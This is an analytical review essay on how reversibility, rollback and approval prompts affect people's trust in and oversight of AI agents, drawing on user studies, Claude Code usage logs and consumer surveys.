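The researchers' boldest claim is that irreversibility, not high stakes, causes the loss of trust. Their evidence is that students were much more comfortable with the submission check than with the email, even though the researchers had rated the check's stakes as higher. A student who hands in the wrong version of an assignment loses marks.

The researchers' own task table undermines this contrast, because it labels both tasks irreversible. If the labels are right, one irreversible task caused a strong reaction and another caused none, so irreversibility alone cannot explain the difference. Alternatively, the label for the submission check may be wrong. The researchers point out that students could verify the agent's choice before acting on it, which implies that the check was reversible. This second reading is more plausible, because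 OpenClaw only identified a file and did not hand in the assignment, which is the step that may be irreversible.

Being able to check the agent's work also lowered the stakes of the submission. The student would lose marks for a wrong answer only if they failed to check it and then submitted the wrong file. In the break-even formula, the loss *L* was large, but the student still had a good chance *q* of noticing the error in time. Any error in the email reached the professor as soon as it was sent, and the chance *r* of a successful recovery was close to zero. A student who cared only about expected loss would also want to be asked about the email and not about the submission, so the ratings don't show that people ignore stakes.

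Comparing the email with the internship task seems fairer, since the researchers assigned both moderate stakes. Students rated their wish to be asked at 4.65 for the email and 2.50 for the internships. However, the internship comparison was advice, which the student could read and ignore. The email was the only one of the five tasks in which the agent did anything that affected another person. It was also irreversible, visible to an outsider and socially awkward to get wrong, and it was an action, while most of the other tasks were advice. The ratings don't show which of these features mattered to the students. They may have had little wish to be asked about a comparison of job offers only because there was nothing to approve.

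Pochampally and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion. They instead make the weaker claim that high stakes alone do not produce the reaction, and they call for a factorial experiment, which would vary reversibility and outside visibility independently while holding the stakes constant. Even the weaker claim needs care, because the study had no task in which the agent itself took a high-stakes action it could reverse.

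A full factorial design would be difficult because, under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, nobody can fully undo a change that an outsider has already seen. An experimenter could easily include an irreversible action that nobody else sees, such as permanently deleting a private note. For a visible action that can be reversed, the experimenter would need a substitute, such as a message that waits in the outbox for an hour so the student can withdraw it before the professor reads it, or a meeting invitation that the student can cancel with an apology.

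*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), which classifies the privacy settings that AI agents could offer, proposes letting users sort tasks into tiers by how sensitive the data are, how large the consequences are or how reversible they are, and then choose the tiers in which the agent may act alone. These criteria can give different answers for the same action. An agent that needs approval only for irreversible actions could make a large but refundable purchase on its own, but would need approval to send a slightly embarrassing email. If it needed approval only for actions with large consequences, the reverse would be true.

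The version of OpenClaw in the study sent emails without showing them first, and the researchers accept that their main result is partly a reaction to this design choice. A preview would have given the students what they asked for, but they still could not have recalled the email after it was sent. In the earlier worked example, if no recovery is possible, a preview would have to catch nine in ten errors for delegation to break even, and more if we count the time spent reading it.

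The researchers argue that their results are conservative, because the students objected even though they knew the email would reach only a test account. Real professors and real grades might well make people more cautious. But people who know that nothing is at stake can also demand safeguards freely, since being interrupted during an experiment doesn't inconvenience them.

### A robot with odd requests

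*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an older experiment that looked at what people did as well as what they said. It studied whether people would follow unusual requests from a home robot that had just made mistakes, and whether it mattered if they could reverse the effects.

*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the team's later account of the experiment, describes how 40 people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a house run by the University of Hertfordshire. In the scenario, they were visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and the robot received them. The robot worked smoothly for some participants. For the others, it carried out a selection wrongly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

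The robot then asked each of them to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters and to pour orange juice into a plant. It also invited them to look up a recipe on the friend's laptop and gave them the friend's password.

People rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as people who had met the working robot. Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness to comply was significantly affected by whether the effects of a request were revocable. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the experiment and reports that people were less likely to do the irrevocable tasks.

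This agrees with the student study and adds evidence about behaviour. But the requests, like the students' tasks, differ in more than reversibility. Pouring juice on a plant is irreversible, but also messy and pointless, whereas looking up a recipe before lunch makes sense. Logging in to a friend's account raises a privacy concern that pouring the juice does not. People may have refused some requests because they were harmful or silly, and the harmful ones happened to be hard to undo.

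The roles are also reversed here, with the robot giving instructions and the person carrying them out. The person therefore has the final say over every irrevocable step, which is what the students wanted, but 27 of the 40 still poured the juice on the plant. When Salem and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions, 26 said in effect that they were simply following instructions, and only 6 expressed regret. Another 8 said that they had complied because it was an experiment or that they wouldn't normally have acted that way. Those 8 answers suggest that people in laboratory studies, including the one with the email, may not act as they would elsewhere.

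People reported less trust in a faulty robot but largely kept cooperating with it, and this gap between ratings and behaviour is the more useful lesson for delegation. The students' questionnaires likewise cannot show whether they would have refused to let OpenClaw send the email, because the researchers told them to delegate all five tasks.

Compliance with a machine also depends heavily on things unrelated to reversibility. Booth and colleagues placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 did, although it could do the same damage inside either way.

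### What surveys add

A non-exhaustive search found no later experiments that changed only whether an action could be undone. Surveys about which tasks people would delegate offer some indirect evidence, but it does not suggest that reversibility alone explains their choices.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 possible jobs for an agent in nine areas of life. Each person judged one job from each area. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional work, but many wrote that they wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say. These answers are consistent with the students' unease about the email, since a person can want help with her correspondence and still insist on sending it herself. The jobs were hypothetical, so respondents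 did not experience an agent sending a message without them.

In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people, most of them in Germany, how independently a car should perform 14 functions. The scale ran from 0, where the driver does everything, to 4, where the car acts alone. At level 1 the car suggests an action, at level 2 it needs the driver's approval, and at level 3 it goes ahead unless the driver vetoes it. Most functions averaged between 1 and 2, so people generally wanted the car to make suggestions or ask for approval.

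The researchers also had people rate the functions on twelve characteristics, including safety risk, privacy, urgency and the risk of social embarrassment, but not reversibility. Reversibility might have influenced some of the preferences. Adjusting the interior lighting, which anyone can change back, averaged 2.48, while overtaking another car averaged 1.48. But starting a film averaged only 0.53, even though a passenger can turn it off.

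## An interface with rollback that people trusted more, though the agent did the same work

The students in the email study could not intervene between giving OpenClaw its instructions and finding that it had sent the message. For *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that lets people control an agent before, during and after its work, and tested whether people trusted the agent more when using this interface. They showed each participant recordings of an agent at work, so the agent performed equally well whichever interface people had.

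### What users could see and change

TaskVM is a prototype interface for agents that operate ordinary applications by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Yang and colleagues give the example of someone who postpones a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team have to change, but her existing flight booking must not. A list of the agent's planned steps doesn't show her which changes have taken effect or whether the booking is still the same.

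TaskVM shows her three sets of values next to the live application. The desired values are what she wants, such as the new date, and she can edit them. The preserved values are facts the agent must leave alone, such as the flight. The observed values are what the applications currently display. A task is complete only when the observed values match the desired ones and none of the preserved values has changed, so an agent that moved the briefing but also changed the flight would fail. Users can thus state some of the limits they normally leave unsaid, though they still have to think of them.

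A separate verifier judges whether the agent succeeded by comparing new screenshots with what the user asked for, without access to the agent's reasoning. When Yang and colleagues ran TaskVM live, the agent and the verifier both used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that the two could make related mistakes. The verifier also checks only the screen, and a new date on a booking page doesn't prove that the airline has processed the change.

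Users can pause the agent, change its goal, save a checkpoint or roll back. TaskVM labels each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a later action can make up for it. To roll back, the agent goes through its record of completed actions and counteracts them one at a time, for instance by unticking a box or sending a cancellation after a mistaken notice. It doesn't load a saved copy of every application. Before the rollback starts, a preview shows the user which effects the agent can undo and which it can't.

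The labels are harder to apply than they look. Yang and colleagues call a mistaken notification compensable because a second message can cancel it, but in their user study they treat a chat message announcing a new meeting time as irreversible. Compensable seems the better label, since a prompt correction would normally make up for the message.

### One recording, two interfaces

The 37 participants came from the laboratory's volunteer pool and were mostly students and researchers, with an average age of about 25. Of the 35 who described their experience, 14 had never used an agent that operates applications or had tried one only once or twice. Everyone used both TaskVM and a simpler interface, in which they watched the agent's screen and typed instructions into a chat box. About half used TaskVM first.

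Participants used each interface for three short tasks, drawn from a set of eight, in simulated applications. In one task, the agent had to "like" a post about a meeting, and the experimenter changed the target to a different post while the agent was working. In another, the agent told a contact that the weekly meeting had moved, and the experimenter then asked for the message to be undone. In others, the post or calendar entry changed before the agent had finished, and the participant had to resolve the conflict.

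Yang and colleagues recorded the agent's runs in advance. When a participant intervened, the software matched the instruction to a prepared branch of the script, and an operator steered people back if nothing matched. The agent's recorded steps, errors and timing were the same for both interfaces, so any difference in trust could not have come from the agent working better in one of them.

### More trust in the same agent

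After finishing with each interface, participants rated it from 1 to 7.

| Rating | TaskVM | Chat | People rating TaskVM higher / chat higher | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.54 | 4.36 | 21 / 7 | 0.003 |
| Could stop or redirect it | 5.68 | 4.43 | 23 / 7 | 0.004 |
| Could correct its mistakes | 5.49 | 4.59 | 20 / 10 | 0.016 |
| Could influence what it did | 5.73 | 5.14 | 14 / 8 | 0.048 |
| Felt in control overall | 5.35 | 4.35 | 19 / 9 | 0.010 |
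| Satisfied with ease, time and support | 5.66 | 4.95 | 20 / 11 | 0.022 |

Ratings of usability, workload and predictability also favoured TaskVM, but those differences could more easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons. If we adjust for the six main scales, the differences in trust and in the combined rating of control (5.56 against 4.63) remain significant, but the difference in satisfaction does not.

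The trust score is the average of participants' ratings of two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". "The system" could mean the agent, the interface or both, so the score doesn't separate trust in the agent from trust in the controls around it. A participant might agree with both statements because she believed she could catch and undo the agent's mistakes, while expecting it to make as many as it would without rollback.

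Eleven participants used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, and two used it a total of four times with the chat interface. Eight of the 11 rolled something back in tasks where nobody had asked for an undo, accounting for 13 of the 17 uses, so people weren't just following the experimenter's requests. The comparison with chat is less informative because Yang and colleagues say the alternatives they tested lacked rollback. Twenty-six of the 37 participants never rolled anything back with TaskVM, so if rollback raised their trust, it did so without their using it.

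### Whether people corrected more mistakes

People felt more able to correct the agent with TaskVM, but the researchers found no sign that they did so more often. In some tasks, the researchers scored whether the participant's own intervention had the required result. With each interface, 12 of 35 people succeeded at the moment of intervention, and 18 of 35 had succeeded by the end of the task.

Strangely, though, no one succeeded with both interfaces. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, and one with neither. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both, and more if some people were simply better at intervening. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened, but this doesn't explain why nobody succeeded with both. A more likely cause seems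 to be something in the schedule, such as which task each person was scored on. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that TaskVM failed to help.

Another test measured how well people understood what the agent had done. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then answered three questions on points such as which changes had taken effect. With chat, their confidence averaged 71%, but they answered all three questions correctly only 45% of the time. With TaskVM, the figures were 70% and 57%. This looks like less overconfidence, but only eight people took the test with both interfaces, and the researchers don't claim that TaskVM improved understanding.

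The result also depends on what people meant by their confidence. They answered 73% of individual questions correctly with chat and 85% with TaskVM, so someone who was "70% confident" because she expected to get about 70% of the answers right was not overconfident with either interface.

### When the extra trust is justified

It can be reasonable to trust the same agent more when it comes with better controls. In the break-even formula, TaskVM left *p*, the chance of an error, as it was in the recordings. But it might raise *q*, the chance that someone notices an error, by showing what had changed, and rollback might raise *r*, the chance that recovery works. A user who can repair more of the same errors has good reason to delegate more, but her extra trust is misplaced if the controls don't work.

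Yang and colleagues accept that replayed recordings can't settle this, because they don't test real recovery. Their evidence on recovery comes from an automated benchmark of 36 tasks with a live model and no human participants. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent using the same model without TaskVM and 17 for one that wrote a plan first. A difference of three or four tasks could easily be chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as either alternative.

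TaskVM obeyed pause and stop commands in all 36 tasks. Its rollback was less reliable, restoring the earlier state in four of six trials. The other two agents had no rollback function and restored nothing in eight trials. TaskVM also passed 17 of 18 harder tests in a separate set, and the one it failed involved rollback. None of the three agents met every requirement in any of the benchmark's three tasks about irreversible actions, although one of TaskVM's main purposes is to warn users about such actions.

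Six trials are far too few to estimate a success rate. But if rollback did work two times in three, the user in the earlier worked example, where an unrepaired error costs $5,000, would lose about $24 per task even if she noticed every error. She would need to know the real rate before deciding to delegate because of the rollback button. Waghmare and Sufi would also want someone to verify beforehand that the recovery path works and protects later work.

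Fourteen participants came back to try TaskVM with a live agent on tasks they invented, and this time the agent failed in unscripted ways, such as getting stuck repeating an action. Two participants asked for automatic checkpoints wherever something might go wrong. The fourteen found the sessions undemanding, but on average they had already found TaskVM much less work than chat in the main study. The researchers had no comparison interface for these sessions and didn't ask about trust, so we don't know whether the higher trust would persist after real failures.

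Even the main study doesn't isolate the effect of rollback. Besides rollback, TaskVM had the editable values, the list of things to preserve, the verifier's reports, the reversibility labels and the pause button, all of which chat lacked. Any of these could have raised trust, and participants may also have guessed which interface the researchers had designed. Comparing TaskVM with a version that lacks only rollback would show how much rollback contributed. Participants also rated each interface only once, so their ratings can't show whether learning that a message was irreversible made them trust the agent less or trust the interface more for telling them. Asking about trust after every task would help.

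### Control and inaccurate automation

Yang and colleagues changed the controls but kept the agent's performance the same. An earlier experiment, *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (Roy, Zhang and Vogel, 2019), varied both the automation's accuracy and its "controllability", meaning how easily and fully a person can modify the automated result. In the experiment, 750 people recruited online played a game with a simulated crane. When the automation got something wrong, players could try it again or fix the result by hand. When controllability was high, players were as satisfied with very inaccurate automation as with accurate automation.

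This fits the forecasting experiments, in which people accepted an imperfect model once they could adjust its forecasts slightly. It may also be sensible, since an error that takes a moment to fix does little harm. But satisfaction is then a very poor measure of accuracy. If people react to agents in the same way, a company that surveyed its users might not find out that its agent had become much less reliable, as long as they could still fix the results easily. Fixing a crane's position by hand also differs from undoing an agent's work, because a player can see where the crane is, while an agent's mistake may be in a file that nobody opens.

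### Purchases and choices that people can reverse

Studies of shopping show what people do when they can back out of a decision, not just how they rate it. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. A shop's return policy can be lenient about the time allowed, the amount refunded, the effort required, which items qualify, and whether customers receive cash or store credit. Overall, lenient policies increased purchases more than returns, according to the trade publication RetailWire.

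So people commit more readily when they can change their minds, and they keep some of the extra things they buy. This is the best evidence here that reversibility affects behaviour, though it concerns products, not agents. A generous return policy may also persuade people by suggesting that the shop has confidence in its goods, and users might similarly take an undo button as a sign that the agent is reliable.

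A long return deadline can lead to fewer returns. In destinationCRM's *Return Policies Affect Consumer Behavior*, Freling suggests that customers who don't need to return something urgently may grow attached to it or forget about it. Forgetting is the greater worry with agents, because a user who has 30 days to restore a deleted folder may put off checking what the agent did until the 30 days are over.

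People also want reversible choices even when these don't make them happier. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to develop photographs and had each of them keep one of two prints and give up the other. Some had a few days to swap, while the rest had to make a final choice. Over the following days, students' preference for the print they had kept grew more if their choice was final than if they could swap. However, students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully.

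A second experiment ruled this out by telling people only afterwards whether their choice was final. Students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 who couldn't exchange their poster had moved it up by about 0.7 places on average, while the 15 who could exchange it ranked it about the same as before. Other students predicted that their feelings wouldn't change in either case. When the researchers described the experiment to another 89 people, 66% preferred the version with exchanges, where people had ended up less pleased.

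The samples were small, and liking a poster is different from trusting an agent. Gilbert and Ebert also point out that being able to change a decision is valuable when its consequences are unclear and a terrible mistake is possible. Those conditions fit much of what people delegate to agents better than they fit choosing a poster. Still, people wanted the option without foreseeing its downside, so the popularity of an undo button is poor evidence of how much good it does.

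### Whether undo makes people check less

According to the argument that undo creates false confidence, people who see an undo button trust the agent more and check its work less. They then miss errors that they could have undone, or let through others that no one can undo. Yang and colleagues' results make it plausible that an undo button increases trust, but whether it also reduces checking appears to be untested. A brief search found no experiment that gave only some people an undo option and measured how much each group checked the agent's work.

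The break-even formula suggests that undo makes checking before an action less valuable and checking afterwards more valuable. In the worked example, if checking beforehand cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, it saves $50 per task when nobody can undo anything, but only 20 cents when people notice and repair every error. If checking afterwards helps people notice nine in ten errors instead of five in ten, it saves about $40 per task when undo always works, and nothing when it never does.

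A sensible user with a reliable undo would therefore let more actions run without prior approval and inspect more of the results. Skipping approvals would suggest false confidence only if the user also stopped checking the results.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports on eight people who worked with agents on tasks with many steps. They were content to confirm the agent's work less often when it was accurate. One said he would rather do the job himself than check every step. Six said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over the agent's screen at any time. This suggests that having a control doesn't necessarily help people decide when to check, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not test undo.

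Research on reversible choices suggests opposite predictions about how closely users will check work they can undo. Freling's suggestion about forgotten purchases implies that people with plenty of time to undo something will put off checking it. Gilbert and Ebert expect closer scrutiny, at least for a while. In their example, a buyer who can still return a small sports car keeps noticing how cramped it is, while a buyer who can't return it learns to love it. A user with an hour to undo an agent's work might likewise examine it more critically than one who can't undo it. But the students who could swap their photographs said they had thought about them no more than the others had, so the evidence for closer scrutiny is also weak.

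An experiment could settle the question by planting the same errors in an agent's work for every participant, including some that undo can't repair. One group would have no undo button, a second would have one, and a third would have one with a plain statement of what it can't restore. The researchers would record which actions people reviewed beforehand, which results they opened afterwards and how many errors they caught. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether labels like TaskVM's prevent overconfidence.

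People might also check too little without being overconfident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that rollback could create moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost. If the shop owner's software supplier restores her files for free whenever an agent damages them, she may skip checking to save time, even if she understands exactly what the supplier can and can't restore. Charging her for each recovery would give her a reason to check, but it might also discourage her from asking for a recovery she needs.

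## How Claude Code users loosen approval, and how few agent actions are irreversible

Usage logs can show whether people check an agent less when they can undo its work, whereas the studies so far mostly asked people how they felt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions between people and agents. It didn't ask anyone about trust, so any explanation in terms of trust is an inference.

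### Two partial views

The first source of data is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for its user. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can link each user's sessions and see when the user approves, interrupts or redirects the agent. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, so we can learn little from these logs about agents that answer customers or pay bills.

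The second source is the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, and the researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from it. They could examine each call and the conversation that led to it, but they couldn't link calls from the same job. They also couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work afterwards, or whether an action was real. Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were tests, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

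For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves. They checked Claude's judgments against internal data where they could.

### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on full auto-approve, which removes the approval prompts. (This differs from auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the human approver.) Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

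More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, though by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every step can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

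The logs don't show whether users were watching the turns they didn't interrupt, though, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

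Anthropic also published the two trends separately, without showing that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. If sessions were all about equally long and the growth of auto-approve explained the whole rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns when auto-approving and 1% otherwise. A gap that wide is possible, since people who see prompts can object at the prompt instead of interrupting, but something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Publishing the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone would help settle this.

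### Other reasons to stop approving

Some users may turn off the prompts because they find them tedious, without expecting fewer errors than before. Others may have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that its defaults push new users towards approving each step, so part of the trend may be users changing those defaults to suit their preferences.

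Cautious users may also have left. In a group of 1,000 new users, 200 might always auto-approve and 800 might never do so. If all 200 auto-approvers stay but only 300 of the others do, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the average new user from the start.

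There is little direct evidence about who left. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people who seemed to be novices at their task abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But people who abandon a session may keep using the product, and novices aren't necessarily cautious.

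The agent was also changing during this period. Someone who signed up in late September could reach their 750th session only months later, and might have been using a better model by then. Following the same people over time, and comparing new and experienced users in the same week, would separate these explanations. Anthropic can link sessions, so it could presumably do both.

Looser supervision may have been justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic staff, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of the company that makes the agent are not typical customers.

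On the API, Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's two explanations for the difference are that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Neither implies that people trust agents more with hard tasks. If errors are also harder to notice in complex work, people supervise least where *q*, the chance of noticing an error, is already low.

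Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since such a rule would slow down a product it sells. Still, its advice to judge oversight by whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene is sound. Its logs are not yet enough to establish that people can do this.

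### What 0.8% per action means for a whole job

Claude classified only 0.8% of the API tool calls as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. These last two figures are probably too high as measures of human oversight, for the same reason as before.

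An agent makes many calls in one job, so even at 0.8% per call, the chance that at least one is irreversible can be much higher. If each call is independent, the chance over *n* calls is 1 − 0.992ⁿ.

| Tool calls in the job | Chance of at least one irreversible action | Average number of irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 40 | 27% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 55% | 0.80 |
| 300 | 91% | 2.40 |

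Jobs of this length are common. In the later Claude Code analysis, Anthropic found that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, or about 40 per session. A single prompt sometimes set off more than 100. The table combines the 0.8% figure from the API with job lengths from Claude Code, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't estimate the risk for Claude Code users.

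Irreversible calls also cluster in certain jobs. An agent that handles customer complaints sends many emails, while one that fixes a program may never send any. Suppose that every job has 100 calls, and that any job with irreversible calls has exactly ten of them. If the average is still 0.8 per job, only 8% of jobs contain any, instead of 55%. So the average matters less to the shop owner than whether the job she gives the agent involves sending, paying or permanently deleting something.

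Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to long jobs. If one agent makes 195 calls to edit code and another makes five calls, the last of which emails a customer, only 0.5% of the calls are irreversible, but one of the two jobs includes an irreversible call.

The 0.8% figure is uncertain because small classification errors can greatly change the estimate for something so rare. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% would be mistakes. If it made no such errors but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true rate would be 1.6%, and the chance of at least one irreversible call in 100 independent calls would be 80%. Some cases are hard for anyone to classify from a log. As Waghmare and Sufi's conditions imply, whether deleting a file is reversible depends on whether a copy exists and who can restore it, and the conversation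 may not include either detail.

Most irreversible actions, such as sending a customer a correct email, do no harm. If the agent got 2% of its irreversible actions wrong, a 100-call job would contain 0.016 harmful ones on average, or about one in every 60 jobs. With the $5,000 loss from the earlier example, these errors would cost an average of $80 a job, so many small jobs would not be worth delegating without a check before the irreversible step.

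### Whether agents write code because code can be reverted

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on the API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. This may be because programmers can undo mistakes. They usually keep code under version control, which stores earlier versions and can restore them, so a bad edit does little harm if someone notices it before release.

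The data fit this explanation but don't test it, because software differs from other work in several ways at once. Anthropic emphasises that code is easy to check because a programmer can run it and see whether it works, whereas checking a legal or medical answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Software engineers were also the first people to build and use agents, and they could install them and fix what broke. Counting tool calls also exaggerates programming's share of agent use, because repeated file edits produce many calls.

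Finance has the same problem of interpretation. PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, reported in its review of the year, *2025*, that banks and payment providers were using agents for jobs such as matching invoices and sorting disputes, "where errors are visible and reversible". That is PYMNTS's description, and it combines visibility and reversibility, which we would want to separate.

How easily an agent's code can be reversed also depends partly on how people set up its tools. TinyFish, a software vendor, says that the coding agent on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, cannot merge its own changes into a project by default, though administrators can relax the restrictions. The default keeps the agent's work easy to reject. A shop could similarly have an agent prepare refunds and hold them until a person releases them in the evening.

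People may also keep the irreversible steps for themselves. In 7% of interruptions in Claude Code, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing, committing or deploying the code (putting it into use, where a fault can reach customers). If this is common, the 0.8% partly reflects what people don't delegate. They may be growing more willing to delegate these steps, since the share of Claude Code sessions spent on operating software, which includes deployment, grew from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026.

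A better test would compare pairs of tasks within software that are equally easy to check but not equally easy to undo, such as changing a test database with a saved copy and changing a live database without one. Researchers could then see whether the same programmers auto-approve them at different rates.

### What people say they would require

Researchers can use surveys to ask about reversal directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that no more than 11% would let AI make purchase decisions in any one category, even household supplies. In August, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported a survey by Croud, a marketing agency, in which 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something without their approving the purchase. These results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who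 would let an agent reorder only toothpaste could still say yes to Croud's question.

Radial, a logistics company, found that 58% of consumers were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, but only 6% had done so, according to Chain Store Age. In the same research, 53% said they would require approval before any purchase, and 39% said they would need to be able to review or cancel purchases without penalty. Since so few had ordered this way, these answers were mostly guesses.

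The survey that comes closest to isolating reversibility is from RTB House, a company that sells online advertising. It surveyed 1,840 people in the US, the UK, France and Japan in June and July 2026, and asked whether they would let an AI tool spend up to $250 of their money on an item that met their requirements. One version of the question assumed that they could return the item within seven days, and the other removed that protection. The trade publication PPC Land gives these shares of people who would be comfortable:

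| Generation | US, with returns | US, without | Other countries, with returns | Other countries, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 35% | 32% | 26% | 25% |
| Millennials | 42% | 34% | 27% | 20% |
| Gen X | 29% | 24% | 22% | 15% |
| Baby boomers | 22% | 11% | 15% | 8% |

(The company's own article, RTB House's *Agentic Commerce*, gives 27%, 26% and 22% as the figures outside the US without the return window. That looks like a labelling mistake.)

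Every group was less willing to delegate the purchase if they couldn't return it. American baby boomers were half as willing, while Gen Z hardly changed. But most people in every group wouldn't delegate it even if they could return it, so judging by these figures, reversibility changes the decision for only a minority. Without knowing how many people were in each group, we can't rule out that the smallest differences are due to chance. And if the same people answered both versions, removing the option to return may have suggested to them that they should be warier.

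RTB House also asked what would make people more comfortable letting an agent buy for them. Approval before checkout came first, at 35%, followed by the ability to cancel immediately after purchase, at 31%. Free or simple returns came fifth, at 28%. People seem to value stopping a mistake slightly more than reversing it, perhaps because approval also covers mistaken purchases they would never have noticed.

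In another commercial survey, *The Delegation Contract*, the research firm Blackbox asked 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan what they would do if an agent made a costly mistake that couldn't be undone, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, commissioned the survey. Only 14% said they would stop using the agent, while 55% would keep it for tasks that don't involve money, and 31% would go on using it for everything and treat the mistake as their own.

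If people behaved like this, an irreversible error would mostly make their trust more functionally specific, in Lee and See's sense, rather than end it. But respondents only imagined losing a hotel payment, and they might react more strongly to a real loss. Blackbox also concludes that successful agents will let people reverse mistakes, although it reports no answers that compare a reversible error with an irreversible one. Its clearest finding about safeguards is that 77% want to approve an agent's actions before it takes them.

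The strongest independent survey is *AI Consumer Research*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. The research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026, using quotas to match the population. Respondents were less willing to use AI that had more autonomy, and only 13% would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data.

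The FCA also asked what people could do if they followed investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT and it went wrong. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to complain or claim. Another 39% didn't know either way, and 21% thought that a firm would have to consider their complaint or that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms, would take it. Among people who already used AI for their personal finances, 41% believed they had at least one of these protections.

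This is false confidence in a remedy for bad advice, not for an agent's own actions, and it was more common among people more willing to delegate. The FCA split regular AI users by whether they trust AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. Among those who do, 39% thought they could complain and 51% were likely to use AI that acts autonomously with their money, compared with 18% and 21% of those who don't. The survey can't show that the mistaken belief makes people more willing to delegate, since a generally trusting person might give both answers. An inexpensive test would be to correct the belief for a random half of respondents before asking about delegation.

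## Approval prompts that people click through, and the automatic check that replaced them

In the shopping surveys, approval before an action was the safeguard people asked for most. Claude Code provided it by default until 2026. Anthropic then concluded that users were approving almost everything, and that a second AI model would stop more of the dangerous actions than users did.

### From prompts to auto mode

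A programmer who wanted to leave Claude Code running on a long task could turn off the approval prompts, but Anthropic advised this only in an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a middle option, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before they run. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for teams on 24 March 2026, and by 10 July all users could turn it on.

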